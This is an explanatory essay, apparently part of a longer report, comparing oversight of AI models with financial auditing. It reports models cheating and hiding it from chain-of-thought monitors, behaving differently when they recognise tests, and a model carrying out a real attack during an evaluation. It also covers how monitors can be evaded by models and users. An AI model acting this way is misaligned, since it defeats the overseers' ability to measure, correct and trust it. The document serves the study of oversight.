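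There is less evidence of what companies do in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes an "uneditable database" of agent actions, but finds that the developer leaves outside vetting to its own discretion. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues examined 85 machine-learning projects that used tools for purposes such as fairness and privacy. The projects generally did not log the resulting measurements, so an auditor would have had little to examine. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

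Brundage and colleagues require tamper-evident logs across a company's whole infrastructure only at their highest level of assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. A tamper-evident log of one monitor's settings and decisions is a much smaller project, and judging by the prototypes, a developer could build one now.

### Cost, privacy, secrecy and legal risk

The digests take little computing or storage. In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. For 10 million events a day, that comes to eight minutes of computing and about 5 gigabytes. Their custodian was a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. At the fees they assumed, storing a digest for every 100 events would cost about $230 a day, and storing one every hour about six cents. With hourly digests, however, an intruder could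 rewrite up to an hour of the log without anyone noticing. A company and an auditor who can agree on a custodian don't need a blockchain. Most of the expense would be for the people who read the log and run the tests.

Protecting users' privacy is harder. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping only digests and edited summaries in the log and storing the full transcripts separately under stricter control. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. This protection fails if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to make old content permanently unreadable while keeping the chain of digests intact. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place but can't judge whether it was right. If a developer deletes transcripts after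 30 days, the second reviews have to take place before then.

Developers also want to keep a monitor's instructions and thresholds secret from attackers. A custodian who holds only digests learns none of this, but an auditor has to see more. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep their material secret from each other. The trial covered only small systems that were not in public use.

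A log can't protect anyone if it is too large to search. Alles and colleagues feared a "digital data dump" and warned that auditors might log everything to protect themselves from blame. Storing each type of information in its own field makes a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for one particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. They had written both the test cases and the questions, so a real investigation would probably be messier. An AI model could do some of the reading, though METR's investigators found that their model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

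The log could also be used against the developer in a lawsuit, for example if an entry shows that staff knew about a problem and left the monitor's threshold unchanged. Alles and colleagues thought that the log could also help auditors defend themselves in court and reduce the cost of their liability insurance. That argument appeals mainly to people who expect the record to look good. Others may discuss awkward decisions by phone and leave them out of the log. A regulator could make such omissions riskier by listing the entries that every log must contain, so that a missing entry is a violation. If a company refuses without good reason to show its log, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

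## What changes when the audited party responds to the audit?

Staff who discuss awkward decisions by phone to keep them out of a log are responding to the audit. So are bank customers who split up cash deposits to avoid a report. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so someone with $27,000 may deposit $9,000 on each of three days. The bank applies the rule correctly and reports nothing. Splitting deposits for this purpose is itself a crime, but to detect it the bank needs another test that covers deposits over several days.

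In this case, the audited party moves its behaviour to where the monitor doesn't check. The monitor itself stays the same, whereas a drifting baseline or a loosened setting weakens it. The move can leave traces. Suppose a bank would normally receive about 100 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 and about 100 between $10,000 and $11,000. If it receives 160 and 40 instead, some customers are probably keeping their deposits under $10,000, though the totals don't show which ones. The Gujarat auditors left a similar trace when they reported so many pollution readings just below the legal maximum.

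### How people respond to continuous auditing

Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008), in *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, reported an experiment with 72 experienced corporate managers, but the journal has since retracted the study. The researchers described assigning each manager at random to periodic or continuous monitoring, and to a bonus based on short-term or long-term performance. They reported one helpful effect and two harmful ones:

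- With short-term bonuses, continuous monitoring made managers less likely to distort real business decisions in order to improve reported profits.
- With long-term bonuses, it made them less willing to change their investment in a risky but viable project, even though more money would have improved the project's chances.
- With either bonus, it made them less willing to continue such a project at all.

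None of this counts as evidence now, because the monitoring study has been retracted. Martin's *The Accounting Review 2015* lists the retraction in that year's July issue. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), Bentley University, Hunton's former employer, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two other papers, but couldn't tell how many more of his papers had the same problem. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 papers, partly because his co-authors could not produce the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. It found no evidence that they had known of his misconduct. Hunton's 2010 paper on continuous monitoring can't replace the study, because Retraction Watch lists it as retracted too.

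*When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?* (Gonzalez, 2012) reports two experiments comparing continuous and periodic auditing. Continuous auditing reduced people's sense that they could get away with fraud more than periodic auditing did when the chance of detection was high, but less when it was low. One possible explanation is that people learn they are safe when frequent checks find nothing. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a fraud, someone who cheats before every one of ten checks has a 60% chance of passing them all.

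Despite these perceptions, participants did not differ in how often they committed fraud. Gonzalez suspects that the neutral wording of the experiments made fraud too easy to justify. Participants also felt somewhat more uncomfortable when a person told them the audit's findings face to face than when a computer did.

In *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees’ Likelihood of Complying*, Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla (2024) asked 125 sales professionals what discount they would give a customer. Company policy forbade discounts above 50%. Continuous auditing had no significant overall effect on their answers. In a crisis, it seemed to make the least conscientious people more likely to break the rule and the most conscientious less likely. Both studies used artificial tasks, but neither gives much reason to assume that people behave better just because software constantly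 checks them.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model's behaviour can come to depend on its monitor in three ways. The model may behave differently when a session looks like a test or appears to be watched. Training may reward behaviour that the monitor fails to flag. Users may change their requests to fit what the monitor lets through.

"Recognising" a test here means only that a model's behaviour depends on features that distinguish tests from ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that these models can increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The article introduces a longer report, *Loss of Oversight* (2026), in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts. In the executive summary, which Taylor posted online, they warn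 that models' responses to tests already threaten the validity of some audits. One of their examples is the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, auditors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If its successor recognises 95%, they will measure 0.05%. The measured rate will be four times lower, although the new model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use.

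A model may also behave worse because it mistakes a real situation for a test. In 2026, UK AISI lost control of Claude Mythos during one of its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real harm, then carried out a real attack while wavering over whether it was in a simulation. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a developer can't correct for the error without knowing its direction.

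Monitoring real traffic avoids part of this problem, because the sessions aren't tests. A model could still behave differently where it expects no monitor. That would do little harm if the monitor covered all traffic, but some developers check only a small sample of certain kinds of traffic. A model that could recognize that traffic might behave well in every session checked.

### When training rewards what the monitor misses

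During training, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a monitor's alerts lower the score, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't flag. The second can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

People under audit can do the same. An auditor might tell a manager that some payments lack a second signature. The manager could have a colleague check each payment before signing, or have the colleague sign everything unread. Either way, the next audit will find every signature in place.

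Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its training tasks, the monitor flags 80% of those cases, and the developer then trains the model to avoid alerts. The invented figures below show two possible results, leaving out false positives.

| | Before training | Fault corrected | Only the signs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model cheats | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of these that the monitor flags | 80% | 80% | 16% |
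| Tasks flagged | 8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Tasks flagged by a second monitor, not used in training | 6% | 1.2% | 6% |

The first monitor's flag rate falls by the same amount either way. In the last column, only the second monitor, which catches 60% of cases throughout, shows that the model is still cheating. The second monitor works as a check only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both read the model's recorded reasoning, training that removes the signs for one will probably remove them for the other.

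The risk is greatest for this recorded reasoning, often called the chain of thought. "Monitorability" means how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several reasons why monitorability might decline. One is direct pressure from a monitor during training, for which it cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. They found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

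The pressure can also be accidental. The reasoning may leak into the material that the software grades, or training on the final answers may change the reasoning because the same model produces both. The study adds another cause, reward misspecification, which means rewarding something other than what the developer wants. It can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor even if no monitor takes part in the training.

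*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), citing an Anthropic document from the same year, describes training at Anthropic that put pressure on a model's reasoning and could have made it harder to monitor. As a remedy, the paper proposes that outside evaluators test whether the reasoning remains a reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in the recorded reasoning. The models also did not reliably admit it when asked. Training pressure could explain this, but the models may also not have needed to write anything down, so the absence of signs of cheating in the reasoning doesn't prove that training removed them.

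A developer can often use its alerts to find the cause of a fault, which avoids both training on the alerts and ignoring known faults. If an alert reveals that a coding task gives full marks to a program that doesn't work, the developer can repair the task and leave the monitor's verdict out of the score. OpenAI found a faulty reward of this kind when it investigated ChatGPT's goblins. Repairing tasks one at a time is slower than training on the alerts, and some faults have no obvious cause to repair.

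Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains from training explicitly for it, whether or not a model's reasoning had already become less useful. This is consistent with the finding of Baker and colleagues, because they penalised reasoning that looked bad, while the later study aimed to preserve information that helps predict what the model will do.

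The same study distinguishes three failures. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, include it in a form that nobody can easily understand, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. The training used in the study mainly addresses the first failure. A better monitor would help with the third but not the first.

### When users adapt their requests

Users learn from a monitor whenever it does something they can see. A user who is refused learns at once that the request went too far, but learns nothing from an alert on a stored transcript until the developer acts on it. Users can therefore learn more easily from checks during a session than from later reviews. Banks face a similar problem when they publish a limit, which is fair to honest customers but also lets dishonest ones know exactly how much they can deposit.

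The best available evidence comes from expert testers. In work on biological misuse, UK AISI found that attacks on two models worked about equally well, but one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to attack. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, though testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. These results suggest that safeguards mainly increase the effort that misuse takes. If an attack takes 40 hours instead of one, many casual users will probably give up, but a determined group may not.

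Testers have time, skill and permission to keep trying, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary users adapt. One real example of adaptation is the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, who had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first.

A developer could look for the same kind of trace as the bank. If a monitor raises an alert at a score of 0.8, and transcripts scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 become much more common while those above 0.8 become rarer, users may be adjusting their requests. A new model, a new kind of customer, or training against the monitor could produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read a sample of the transcripts.

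### Where experts expect oversight to weaken

Taylor and colleagues examined auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. They reviewed the literature and interviewed people, including some from frontier developers, governments, charities and universities. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and concluded that it probably would without intervention.

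| Source of evidence | How it helps now | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasoning | Gives the most informative signal for monitoring | Models may reason without readable text |
| Actions | Reveal harm that is obvious from the action itself | More complex work may make harmful actions harder to recognise |
| Tests before release | Reveal unwanted behaviour | Models may recognise the tests and adjust |
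| Stored memories and messages | Let investigators read what a system kept or sent | Systems may store them as numbers that people can't read |
| Internal activations | Let simple probes detect some problems | More advanced methods may not mature in time |

Changes in how agents store memory would especially affect investigations. After an incident, an investigator may want to know what an agent remembered from an earlier session, which today's systems usually store as text. If future models also update their weights between sessions, the version that caused the incident may no longer exist unless the developer saved a copy.

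The experts disagreed about whether models would move to "latent" reasoning, which takes place entirely in internal numbers. They also disagreed about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm, and how much weight to give tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A panel of 25 people can show where experts disagree but can't establish how likely each outcome is. The report's ratings are also its writers' judgments, and they apply to the period before AI fully automates its own research.

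Later evidence supports the concern about recorded reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites tests by OpenAI and AISI in which OpenAI's Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. Astra was also better at controlling what its reasoning contained. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) concludes that outsiders are becoming less able to understand frontier models through the models' reasoning. A model that can solve a task without written reasoning may still write its reasoning down, so this ability alone doesn't show how much a monitor has lost.

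The report also describes ways oversight could improve. Developers already use simple probes of internal activations in some products. Training models to be honest, for example by getting them to confess misbehaviour, is at an early stage, but many of the experts thought it could become central with enough effort. The main doubt is whether a model that is honest in training will stay honest in real use.

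Taylor and colleagues think existing methods could probably have prevented some past failures. They recommend using several kinds of monitoring, measuring whether each still works, leaving the most informative sources out of training, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. In his own introduction, Taylor calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thinks it can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad.

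### Can monitoring deter a model?

Auditing is supposed to prevent wrongdoing as well as find it. In the simplest account of deterrence, people refrain if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what they would lose, exceeds what they would gain. An employee who could steal $1,000 but would lose $20,000 if caught should refrain once the chance exceeds 5%.

A randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia provides good evidence that audits can deter misconduct. *Monitoring Corruption* compared engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. In some villages, officials announced that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points, so more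 than two-thirds of it remained even when people knew that an audit was coming.

Deterrence works differently for a model. An employee considering theft can weigh the risk of losing a job, money or freedom. A model has no salary, and it usually keeps no memory of a reprimand after the session ends. Retraining is the nearest thing to a punishment, but it changes the model's behaviour directly, so it can reduce cheating even if the model never anticipates being retrained.

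A model might still behave well because it expected developers to detect and correct bad behaviour. That would resemble deterrence, and it would fail wherever the model expected nobody to look. Expecting a check can also lead to bad behaviour. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly because they expected a scorer to check their methods. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the Indonesian one on models, so a developer has little basis for treating deterrence as a safeguard.

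Rewards may be easier to apply to AI models. In *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, an online experiment with people, Henderson found that small chances of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment, while small rewards did nothing or made matters worse. A developer can reward a model's honest confessions during training, but that also works by changing the model, so results about human motives may not predict the outcome.

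Deterrence can still work on the people around a model, since users can lose their accounts and employees who turn off a monitor can lose their jobs. But Gonzalez's experiments suggest that a monitor that runs all the time but rarely catches anyone may do less to deter them from misuse than its developer hopes.

### Why a model is easier to examine than a manager

Monitors of AI models can see some things that auditors can't. An auditor sees a manager's payments and emails but not the conversations and private thoughts behind them. An agent's transcript can include its written reasoning as well as its actions. miclchen reports in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and reviews the complete history within 30 minutes of a session ending. But even a complete record doesn't include reasoning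 that the model never wrote down.

A developer can also restart a model from the same point in a session with one detail changed, such as a sign that the session is a test. An auditor has no equivalent way to find out what a manager would have done without an audit. Earlier runs don't affect later ones, because the model doesn't remember them. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs with the sign and in 30 of 1,000 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 such experiments, so the sign probably affects the model's behaviour.

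Auditors can test the same model again months later if the developer has kept its weights. If someone invents a better test in December, auditors can run it on the version released in June, whereas an employee will have changed by then and may have heard about the test. Auditors can also give the old and new models the same tasks and compare what they do, to check whether training corrected a fault or only hid it.

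A rerun is more faithful the more of the original conditions the developer can restore. An agent's session may have depended on a website that has since changed or on messages from hundreds of other agents. The developer therefore needs to save the instructions, tool results and settings as well as the weights. If models begin to learn continuously while in use, the developer will also have to save copies of the model often enough to recover the version that was running when something went wrong.
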